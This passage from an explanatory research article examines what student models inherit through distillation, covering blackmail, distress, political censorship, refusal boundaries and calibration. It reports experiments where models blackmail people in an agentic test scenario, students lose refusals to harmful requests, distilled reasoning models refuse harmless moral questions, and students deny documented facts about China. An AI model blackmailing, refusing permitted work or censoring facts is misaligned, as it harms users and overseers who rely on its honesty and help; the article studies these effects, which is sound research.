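Role-play can't be the only source, though. Almost every group of prompts the team tried had some effect on blackmail, especially when the team added a little Gemini data to the Olmo data. One group had only 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, that at least one of the two models had refused. Using Gemini's answers to those prompts increased blackmail, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. For doubt about the date, only the date prompts had more effect than the size of their group would predict.

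A low blackmail rate can also mean that a model never noticed the opportunity:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices})$$

Olmo itself almost never noticed the opportunity, so its clean record is weak evidence about its values. The Flash student trained on Olmo's data is more informative, because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Flash students but was the least likely to act on it.

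### Distress and blackmail in open models

An independent researcher has since repeated parts of the study with open models. Each student trained with LoRA on 20,000 answers to prompts from the same Olmo collection, and each teacher came from a different model family than its student.

In the distress experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B and the student was Qwen3.5-9B with only pre-training. Before training the student, the researcher deleted the 1,011 Gemma answers in which a judge model found even the slightest negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for distress, higher than a copy trained on a Llama model's answers. Deleting all 1,988 answers flagged in any of three judging passes lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. The student's distress was much milder than Gemma's, and most of its emotional replies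 scored 1 or 2.

This disagrees with the Gemini study, where the choice of teacher made little difference to distress. Gemma 3 27B is one of the most easily distressed models, so its answers may have contained more distress for a student to learn.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been trained as a chat assistant.

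| Training of the Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Training on Gemma's answers moved the student's rate about a fifth of the way to the teacher's. The rate rose in all three training runs, to between 21% and 31%. Deletion again had no effect, but replacing 4% of the answers undid about four-fifths of the increase. The remaining rate was still above the 2% of the model that wrote the replacements, so role-play accounts for most of the transfer but perhaps not all.

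Blackmail didn't pass to two other students. Qwen3.5-9B took part in the scenario but blackmailed in at most 1% of trials, and in one transcript it set the emails about the affair aside as personal. Llama-3.2-3B never got above 3%, which was one case in 30, but this is weak evidence because almost half of its attempts broke down into gibberish. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because the teacher's answers were the same kind that changed Nemotron's behavior, yet Qwen didn't take up the trait.

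### Why deletion fails

DeepMind considered seven explanations. The table sets them against the evidence from both studies.

| Explanation | How the trait would survive deletion | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak forms of the trait, and the student generalises from them | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Text unrelated to the trait carries it | Weakened, because teachers and students start from different weights |
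| A persona from pre-training | The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as it expects Gemini to act | Weakened |
| A persona from fine-tuning | The student infers what sort of assistant wrote the answers, and that sort has the trait | Still plausible |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the student falls back on pre-training | Weakened for blackmail and dates, plausible for distress |
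| Odd prompts | The selection of prompts distorts what the student learns, whoever answers them | Weakened for blackmail and dates, plausible for distress |
| Fixed in pre-training | Any fine-tuning data would bring the trait out | Contradicted for blackmail and dates |

The evidence against subliminal learning is a little weaker for Gemini than for the open models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights, but Google distills Flash models from larger ones, which could make these two more alike than models from separate companies. Different starting weights also don't rule out phantom transfer, which occurs across model families.

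A more direct test contradicts the idea of a persona from pre-training. The open-model researcher deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name and trained the distress student again. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as distressed. DeepMind adds that Gemini's three traits responded differently to the same changes in data, which wouldn't happen if they all depended on a single Gemini persona.

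The two best remaining explanations are mild examples of the trait and a persona that the student infers from the fine-tuning data. The first requires only that many examples each have a weak influence. Suppose a filter finds the 5% of answers that show the trait most clearly, and each of them affects the student ten times as much as any other answer. Deleting them removes about a third of the total influence (0.5/(0.5 + 0.95)).

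The second treats training as a kind of inference. Let *A* be an assistant with the trait and *B* one without it. For a learner that weighs evidence perfectly, each answer *y<sub>i</sub>* to a prompt *x<sub>i</sub>* shifts the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Deleting an answer removes one term from the sum and leaves thousands of others that favour *A*. Replacing it with an answer that *B* would be more likely to give also adds a term that favours *B*. So this explanation, too, predicts that replacement will work better than deletion, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The steady rise in date doubt, which DeepMind counts as mild support for personas, is only very mild support, because a perfect learner with thousands of answers would switch abruptly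 from *B* to *A* as Gemini's share grew.

Rosser and Lee give more evidence in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a project that two of the DeepMind researchers supervised. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as leaning liberal, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used a judge model and several measurements of the model's internals to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

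For most behaviours, deleting the top-ranked examples worked no better than deleting the same number at random, with refusal the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases less.

Rosser and Lee also trained the model on nothing but coding problems, and most of the behaviours came back. They suspect that OLMo learned a general assistant character from chat-like text late in the training before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. By the test for inheritance, such behaviours come from the base student, so deleting the teacher's answers won't remove them. A general assistant character can't explain blackmail or date doubt in Gemini, which depended on the teacher.

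Replacing examples with edited versions can also fail. After the bold markers were stripped from every training example, the model still used bold text as often as before. The edited examples kept everything else, including lists and headings, so the model may still have learned the style of writing that bold text goes with.

Deletion does work when a trait has a single clear source. In another test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which can make a model misaligned on other subjects, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%. When a judge model chose which 6,000 to delete, its choices included 97% of the bad examples, and the rate fell to zero.

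### Censorship from Chinese models

Political censorship is the trait that most concerns the public, because American companies use Chinese open models as teachers. The open-model researcher tested whether a student would pick it up from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, whose answers denied documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs about 44% of the time. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, which had only been pre-trained, and the test had 90 questions.

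Before training, the student denied about 1% of the facts. After training on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, it denied about 35%, even though a filter had removed every answer it flagged as sensitive in China. The filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers. Early follow-up work raises the possibility that answers about politics in general carried the trait.

Adding examples had a large effect. The researcher wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. The answers to these prompts made up only 3% of the data, but they influenced the student's denials more than the rest did. When the new answers came from Qwen, the student denied 48% of the facts. When they came from Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on these subjects, it denied about 5%.

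In July 2026, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla reported in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that censorship did not transfer. They work at CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship, so CTGT has a commercial interest in finding that it doesn't transfer. However, the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese teachers, and the company has published its prompts, scoring rules and code for others to check.

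The measurement is careful. Yu and colleagues wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about a subject sensitive in China and one about a similar event elsewhere. One pair asks about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Judge models from four American companies scored how censored each answer was from 0 to 100. A model that avoids all painful subjects would score high on both questions, so the difference between them isolates censorship about China. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the main student was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On the 76 most political pairs, the average scores were:

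| Model | China question | Matched question | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Student taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| Student taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

DeepSeek scored as more censored on the China question in 87% of the pairs. Its student did so in 49%, and chance would give 50%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The student therefore shows nothing close to the teacher's level of censorship, though the experiment could miss a shift of a few points. The experiment includes both comparisons that the test for inheritance requires.

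The training method makes the result less informative. In *Show HN*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that the student first tried to solve a finance problem, and the system inserted a hint where its reasoning went wrong. The student then wrote its own continuation, and training covered about the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek wrote the hint in the version it taught. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* reports that the data consisted of 176 examples of this kind and 181 supervised completions, with no content sensitive in China.

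This exposes the student to a teacher much less than output-only distillation does. At 100 tokens each, the 176 examples come to 17,600 tokens, all written by the student itself, while Gemma's 20,000 answers in the distress experiment came to about 18 million tokens. The student that wrote its own hints also did as well on finance problems as the one taught by DeepSeek. So by the standard of inheritance, even the student's improved finance skill didn't come from DeepSeek in particular, and it would be surprising if the student had picked up the censorship.

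Commenters on cgorlla's post objected that finance problems could never have taught a model to censor. Someone replied that the experiment was meant to test transfer through unrelated data. That is reasonable to test, since many companies distil for one narrow task. But the experiment doesn't support the broader claim in the post's title, that distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship.

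### What could explain the conflict

The two censorship experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Qwen to Llama | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 3 billion parameters, only pre-training | 120 billion parameters, already an assistant |
| Teacher's contribution | 20,000 full answers on many subjects | Short hints on finance problems |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Gap between China questions and matched questions |
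| Result | From 1% to about 35% | No detectable change |

cgorlla suggests that censorship didn't transfer because teacher and student had different starting weights. That can't explain the conflict, because Qwen and Llama have different starting weights too.

The difference between the students is a more likely explanation. A model with only pre-training has to learn how to be an assistant from the teacher's answers, and may also take on the teacher's political views. GPT-OSS already had settled ways of answering questions about China. But neither size nor earlier training as an assistant reliably protects a student from picking up the teacher's traits. Nemotron was also a finished assistant with about 120 billion parameters, and it picked up blackmail from a teacher in another model family after training on 20,000 general answers.

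The 35% could also include ordinary errors. A model with 3 billion parameters gets many facts wrong, and once it has learned to answer confidently, some of its mistakes will look like denials. Without matched questions about other countries, it is hard to tell how much of the 35% is censorship. The 660 added prompts don't settle this, because honest answers about China would correct ordinary ignorance as well as censorship.

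The most likely explanation is the training text. CTGT's student saw very little that DeepSeek wrote, all of it about finance, while the Llama student saw thousands of Qwen's complete answers on a wide range of subjects. To test this, a researcher could train each student separately on general answers and on finance answers, with the same number of tokens in each set. A censoring teacher and an honest teacher would each write both sets, making eight training runs, all scored on CTGT's matched pairs. If the breadth of the text explains the results, both students should show a gap after training on the censoring teacher's general answers but not on its finance answers. If the student's starting point explains them, Llama should show a gap after training on either of that teacher's sets, and GPT-OSS should show none.

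Anyone could check, without training another model, whether the Llama student treats the Great Leap Forward differently from the Holodomor, because the student's weights and CTGT's questions are public. CTGT plans to train a Chinese base model such as Qwen on a Chinese teacher. That would test whether a shared lineage matters, but the pre-trained Qwen3.5-9B already censors some answers about China, so the result will depend heavily on comparing the student before and after distillation.

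## Refusals

In the censorship experiments, the outcome seemed to depend on how much of the teacher's text touched on relevant subjects. Refusals of dangerous requests raise the same problem, because a prohibition is visible only when a situation calls for it. People learning prohibitions face this problem too. Someone who picks mushrooms with an expert sees which kinds the expert takes, but can learn that a kind is off limits only if it turns up and the expert leaves it. Even then, the learner may think the expert didn't notice it.

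Research on negative observational learning suggests that watching other people fail may not help much either. Spoken advice helped people build baskets that rarely broke, but a student model gets no such advice unless the teacher model's outputs include reasons.

A model's refusal is at least easier to see than a mushroom left in the ground, because the model writes it out. A student can copy three parts of it:

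- The wording is what the model writes when it declines, such as "I can't help you get into his email."
- The readiness is how often it declines across some set of requests.
- The boundary is the line between the requests it declines and those it answers.

A student can refuse as often as its teacher, and in the same words, but still refuse the wrong requests. Suppose a teacher refuses the most harmful 40% of a set of requests. A student that refused a random 40% in the teacher's exact words would agree with the teacher, on average, about whether to refuse only 52% of the requests (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6).

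### Many boundaries fit the same data

Imagine a scale of harm from 0 to 1, and a teacher that refuses everything above 0.6. A developer collects the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, which all lie below 0.3, and to blatantly dangerous requests, which all lie above 0.9. The teacher answers all the ordinary questions and refuses all the dangerous requests. Any student with a boundary between 0.3 and 0.9 would do the same, so the training data can't tell these students apart. On new requests spread evenly along the scale, they would behave very differently:

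| Student's boundary | Mistakes on the training prompts | Disagreements with the teacher on new requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | None | 30%, all needless refusals |
| 0.6 | None | None |
| 0.8 | None | 20%, all answers to requests the teacher refuses |
| 0.9 | None | 30%, all answers to requests the teacher refuses |

The student's final boundary depends on its prior. If the base student already had a boundary of 0.8, nothing in the data would move it. A learner that took the midpoint between the nearest examples would get 0.6, but only because the gap happens to be centred there. If the dangerous prompts had started at 0.7, it would have got 0.5.

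Prompts inside the gap would help, but more recipes and bomb threats wouldn't, because they lie outside it. If the developer could rate harm precisely, six well-chosen requests would narrow the range of possible boundaries from 0.6 to less than 0.01, since each answer from the teacher would halve it. Narrowing it that far with requests scattered at random across the gap would take about 120.

Real refusal boundaries are harder to copy than a cutoff on a single scale of harm, because refusal may depend on the subject, the level of detail and who seems to be asking. Near the boundary, a model may also refuse a request in one sample and answer it in the next, so a single sample doesn't show which side the request is on.

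### Harmless training wears refusals down

In this example, the student keeps its own boundary wherever it has no training prompts, but real students don't reliably do this. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each student learned from a teacher in its own model family, using everyday instructions from the Dolly collection. Half of the training loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from Dolly's human-written answers. Another copy of each student trained on the human-written answers alone.

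The table gives the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model went along with, according to a judge model. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are sets of requests that a model should refuse.

| Student and test | Before training | Human answers only | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
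| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

All three students complied with harmful requests more often after distillation, although the training data was harmless. Much of this increase was unrelated to the teacher. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose by an average of 15 points with or without a teacher. On HarmBench, it rose by 16 points with a teacher and 9 points without one, and most of that difference came from the Llama student. By the standard of inheritance, a loss of refusals is not inherited if training on human-written text would also cause it.

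A likely reason for the loss is that nearly all the training answers comply. Each one makes the student a little more likely to answer any request, harmful or harmless, because the same weights handle both. Budathoki and colleagues also measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were in the students' activations. Distillation reduced this separation by about half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. This suggests that the students distinguished the two kinds of request less clearly, at least in Gemma. The reduced separation can't fully explain the loss, because Llama had the smallest reduction but the largest rise on HarmBench.

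The format of the training text also affected refusals. When the text left out the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 3 points instead of 35, but Llama's compliance on HarmBench still rose by 18 points. Students trained without the markers also improved less at following instructions.

These students learned from probabilities as well as text, but *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used text alone. Tang and Yen made versions of two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, that differed in how willing they were to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Each version wrote correct answers to the same science questions, and three smaller models were trained on those answers. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

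Afterwards, the students' refusals on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench showed no consistent relation to which version had taught them. The teachers' refusals barely differed, so this result is little evidence that text from harmless prompts doesn't pass on refusals. The three Qwen teachers complied with between 4.5% and 5.5% of HarmBench requests and between 29% and 31% of SORRY-Bench requests.

### Refusing the wrong things

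Students can also come to refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared models that reason step by step with ordinary chat models from the same families. It looked separately at models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, models fine-tuned on written reasoning, and models trained by reinforcement learning.

One test contained short scenarios with questions about whether someone's action was wrong. These questions are harmless, so a model should answer them. Another test covered events from August to December 2025, after the training data of all the models ended. A model that doesn't know what happened should decline to answer.

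| Models | Refused harmless moral questions | Declined questions about later events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat models | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Distilled from a reasoning model | 32.0% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuned on written reasoning | 82.7% | 77.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The distilled students refused about 60 times as many harmless moral questions as the ordinary chat models did, but only a third as many questions that they had no way to answer. On requests designed to draw out harmful answers, they had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for ordinary chat models. They were more careful with personal information, disclosing it 5% of the time after seeing examples of how to protect it, compared with 22% for ordinary chat models.

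The students refused more on some subjects and less on others, so a single change in their readiness to refuse can't explain the pattern. Each subject seems to have its own boundary for refusal, and training seems to have moved these boundaries in different directions. This would be expected if the training text was mostly about mathematics and code, and so did little to fix the students' behaviour on other subjects.

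It is hard to tell how much of the drop in refusals came from the teacher, because Kini and colleagues compared the students with ordinary chat models, which aren't always what the students were before distillation. DeepSeek made one of the students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from a mathematics model that had never been trained as a chat assistant. The chat model it was compared with had been through safety training that this student never received, so the student may have lacked some of the missing refusals before distillation.

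A second difficulty is that similar teaching produced opposite results. Both DeepSeek's distilled students and s1.1, one of the models fine-tuned on written reasoning, learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1 model. If R1's own refusal behavior determined when its students declined, the two groups' results should be closer than 77% and 8%. The amount of text may matter more, since s1.1 had only about 1,000 examples and the distilled students had hundreds of thousands.

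The very high refusal rates should also be interpreted carefully. On the moral questions, the models fine-tuned on reasoning were right 25.7% of the time and refused 82.7% of the time, which adds up to more than 100%. Either some responses counted as both correct answers and refusals, or the accuracy figure leaves out refused questions. These models also answered almost no factual questions correctly, even about events within their training data, so some of the refusals may come from damage to the models rather than from caution.

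### How much of a weakened refusal gets through

Testing whether refusals pass from teacher to student requires changing the teacher's refusals while keeping everything else the same. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened each model's refusals to several degrees and had every version answer the same roughly 1,000 harmless prompts. Students from the same model family then trained on the written answers, and a control student trained on answers from the unweakened teacher.

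König and colleagues gave all the models 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio, the share of the teacher's change that reached the student:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{weakened teacher's compliance} - \text{original teacher's compliance}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that nothing reached the student, and 1 means that everything did. The ratio is roughly 1 − *λ* in the earlier formula for copying and rebuilding. The table leaves out the mildest weakening, which hardly changed the teachers.

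| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Qwen student's compliance rose steadily with its teacher's, but the Llama student kept nearly all its refusals until its teacher had lost almost all of its own. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training was stronger and lasted longer, but they didn't test this.

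The comparison with the control student makes this better evidence than the studies of harmless distillation. Both students answered the same prompts and had the same training settings, and ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance by only one or two percentage points. The individual rates are still imprecise because there were 100 test requests, and the 95% interval for the Qwen student's 60% runs from about 50% to 69%. At the strongest weakening, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses were garbled, so 0.25 is a more reliable figure for Llama than 0.32.

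It is less clear what passed from teacher to student. König and colleagues call the effect subliminal, but they removed only repetitive or broken answers. A teacher with weakened refusals might also leave warnings out of its harmless answers or sound more eager to help, and a student could learn from that as it would from any visible style. They also didn't include a teacher altered in some unrelated way. Such a teacher's text might weaken refusals too, in which case the ratios partly measure how much the teacher was altered.

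This result differs from that of Mansurov and colleagues, who planted triggered refusals in their teachers and found that students did not learn them from sampled text. A plausible reason is that a trigger affects only the prompts that contain it, while a general change in willingness to help could slightly alter the tone of every answer. If that is right, a student trained on answers to harmless prompts can learn how willing its teacher is to help, but not a specific rule about what to refuse.

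### Training on refusals directly

A developer who wants the student to refuse can include refusals in the training text, preferably with the teacher's reasons. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students were trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety, how safe they became depended on which teacher wrote it. A gap between student and teacher remained, and some larger, more capable teachers were worse at making particular students safe. When the students answered the same request eight times, some answers were safer than others, so they had learned more of a tendency to refuse than a strict rule.

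Training on another model's refusals can weaken a model's reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each trained on refusals the other had written, and both lost some reasoning ability even though they were similar in size.

Research on people suggested that explanations would help a learner apply a rule to new cases. *ThinkSafe* tested a similar idea by removing the reasoning from the refusals in the training data. For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, this changed the average safety score by only 2.6 percentage points and lowered the reasoning score from 44% to 42%. The effect differed between models, and written reasons may matter more for student models that are better able to follow them.

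A student model can learn to refuse from a teacher without learning the teacher's boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the teacher refused almost everything, including harmless requests, so a student that copied it fully would be useless. The student trained on only 100 harmful requests. It wrote its own answers, and training used the teacher's probabilities to correct it on only 50 tokens associated with refusing.

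With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, average compliance across seven sets of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. The average score on five tests of general ability hardly changed, going from 68.9% to 69.2%. The student didn't acquire the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. For Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

The lack of harmless requests in the training data was useful here, because the student kept answering them as it had before. Budathoki and colleagues' students had no harmful requests in their training data, and they lost refusals on those requests. One reason for the difference may be that SafeSteer adjusts few tokens on few prompts, so it has less opportunity to disturb other behavior. SafeSteer also relies on the teacher's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether 100 sampled refusals would work as well.

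### Do copied models lack the original's safeguards?

American AI companies say that models distilled from theirs without permission don't have the same safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic called such models "unlikely to retain those safeguards". On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, stated in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that models distilled for coding have "learned little, if any, of the safety training" of the originals. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee that safeguards are often lost when a company copies capabilities.

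According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a US government memo that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols". By October, Anthropic was writing that companies had released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". A safeguard may be missing because it failed to copy, because someone removed it, or because the new developer never built one. Only the first reason concerns what a student can learn from samples.

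The campaigns that Anthropic described probably copied refusals poorly. They mainly targeted skills such as coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and prompts for these skills rarely call for a refusal. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. If one in 10,000 had provoked a refusal, the data would contain about 1,300 refusals, and a developer who wants working code would probably delete them. Rosser and Lee found that deletion works better on refusals than on most other behaviours.

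Some safeguards also lie outside the model. Toner told the Senate that the leading US companies monitor their services for misuse, detect it and report it, with mixed success. Training on a model's answers can't copy a system that monitors and closes accounts, so even a student with exactly the teacher's refusals would have less protection around it than the original service.

A company that wants its model to learn the teacher's refusals can collect them by sending the teacher dangerous requests. Similarly, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from them. So if a student model lacks one of the teacher's safeguards, the reason may be the developer's choice of prompts more than any limit on what a model can learn from text.

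Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the Forum's brief gives refusal rates to support the claim. Outsiders can measure how often a model that a company allegedly distilled refuses dangerous requests, and compare this with the supposed teacher. But the result can't show what distillation did. Suppose the teacher refuses 90% of some set of requests and the other company's model refuses 40%. Several histories lead to the same figure:

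| Before distillation | After distillation | After the company's other training | What distillation did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | Passed on some refusals |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | Wore down existing refusals |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | Passed on most refusals, which later training removed |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | Nothing; the company added its own refusals |

The public sees only the 40%. There is also usually more than one alleged teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models from four companies as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and 18 for Moonshot AI's models. These teachers may refuse different requests, so there is no single original to compare the student with. Even the capability gain from any one campaign, which is the campaign's purpose, is "difficult to measure from the outside", according to Just Security.

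The controlled experiments support a narrower claim than the one the companies make. Training on a teacher's answers to harmless prompts can weaken a student's existing refusals, and it gives the student little information about which requests the teacher would refuse. But training on answers written by people has a similar effect, so a distilled model's refusals may be no weaker than those of a model that its developer fine-tuned on ordinary text.

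The companies could test their claim themselves. OpenAI has already trained students on the outputs of one of its own models. It could apply the test for inheritance to such students' refusals by training a second group on a model that refuses less and comparing the two groups. If both groups refused the same requests, the first teacher's safeguards would have failed to copy. OpenAI could then test whether the choice of prompts was responsible by adding requests near the boundary between what that teacher answers and what it refuses, and training the students again.

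## Calibration

A model may decline a request because the answer would do harm or because it can't answer. Calibration includes distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. The student's training text includes the teacher's expressions of confidence, but these describe the teacher's chances of being right, which may be higher than the student's.

### Two kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives an answer, such as 0.90 for "Canberra", or the confidence it states in words, such as "I'm about 80% sure". The two can differ because ordinary training doesn't force the number a model writes to match the probabilities it computes.

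Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written "so the city must be York", it is almost certain to answer "York", however doubtful the reasoning was. Researchers therefore often sample many answers to the same question and count how many agree.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

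The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. Larger groups count for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. An invented model that answers 100 questions shows how it works:

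| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to the ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 points | 2 points |
| All | 100 | 65 (65%) | | 15 points |

Some studies report only the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which here is 76% minus 65%, or 11 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the 50% group cancels some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

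A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. If this model assigned 65% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. We therefore also need to measure how well confidence separates the two.

### How sampling makes a student too sure

With enough samples, a capable student matches the probabilities that produced its training text. These are the teacher's own probabilities only if the developer samples at a temperature of 1. A model's probabilities are proportional to *e<sup>z</sup>*, where *z* is the logit. A temperature of *T* divides each logit by *T*, which makes them proportional to *e<sup>z/T</sup>*, the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T*. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the probability of token *a* is

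$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, so the likelier answer is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the teacher's outputs are sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the student learns to give that answer a probability of 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845.

| Sampling temperature | Probability the student learns for the likelier answer | Overconfidence |
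| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.638 | −6 points |
| 1 | 0.700 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.770 | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 14.5 points |
| 0 | 1.000 | 30 points |

The more likely answer is right only 70% of the time in every row, so all the extra confidence is unjustified. A developer who knows the sampling temperature can undo the distortion if that temperature was above 0. For instance, a student trained on text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 reproduces the teacher's probability of 0.7 when it runs at a temperature of 2. At a sampling temperature of 0, the less likely answer never appears in the data, so its probability can't be recovered.

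Dropping unlikely tokens before sampling has a similar effect. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the Canberra example, this leaves "Canberra" and "Sydney" and raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.90 to 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93.

Busbridge and colleagues tested the most extreme case with students of 198 million parameters. Some students learned the teacher's full probabilities over existing web text. Others learned only the teacher's most likely token at each position, which is the token it would output at temperature 0. The students trained on full probabilities were well calibrated against the actual next words, while those trained on only the top token were overconfident.

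Increasing the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens made students trained on only the teacher's top token more overconfident, but improved the calibration of students trained on the full probabilities. The top-token students learned their target correctly, since their confidence matched how often a token was the teacher's first choice, but they were overconfident because the teacher's first choice is not always right.

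Random samples avoid this problem. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter students with a teacher ten times as large. Storing all the teacher's probabilities takes too much space, so they compared ways of storing only a few at each position.

| What the student got at each position | ECE |
| --- | --- |
| The teacher's 3 most likely tokens | 10.6% |
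| Its 12 most likely tokens | 4.7% |
| Its 50 most likely tokens | 2.2% |
| Random draws, with 2.4 different tokens on average | 1.0% |
| All its probabilities | 0.7% |

A few random draws worked better than the 50 most likely tokens, because random draws include unlikely tokens at the right rate. This is encouraging for output-only distillation at a temperature of 1, where every token is a random draw. However, the students in both experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities or choices at each position of existing text, so neither experiment was output-only. Both experiments also measured calibration in predicting the next word, which is different from calibration in answering factual questions.

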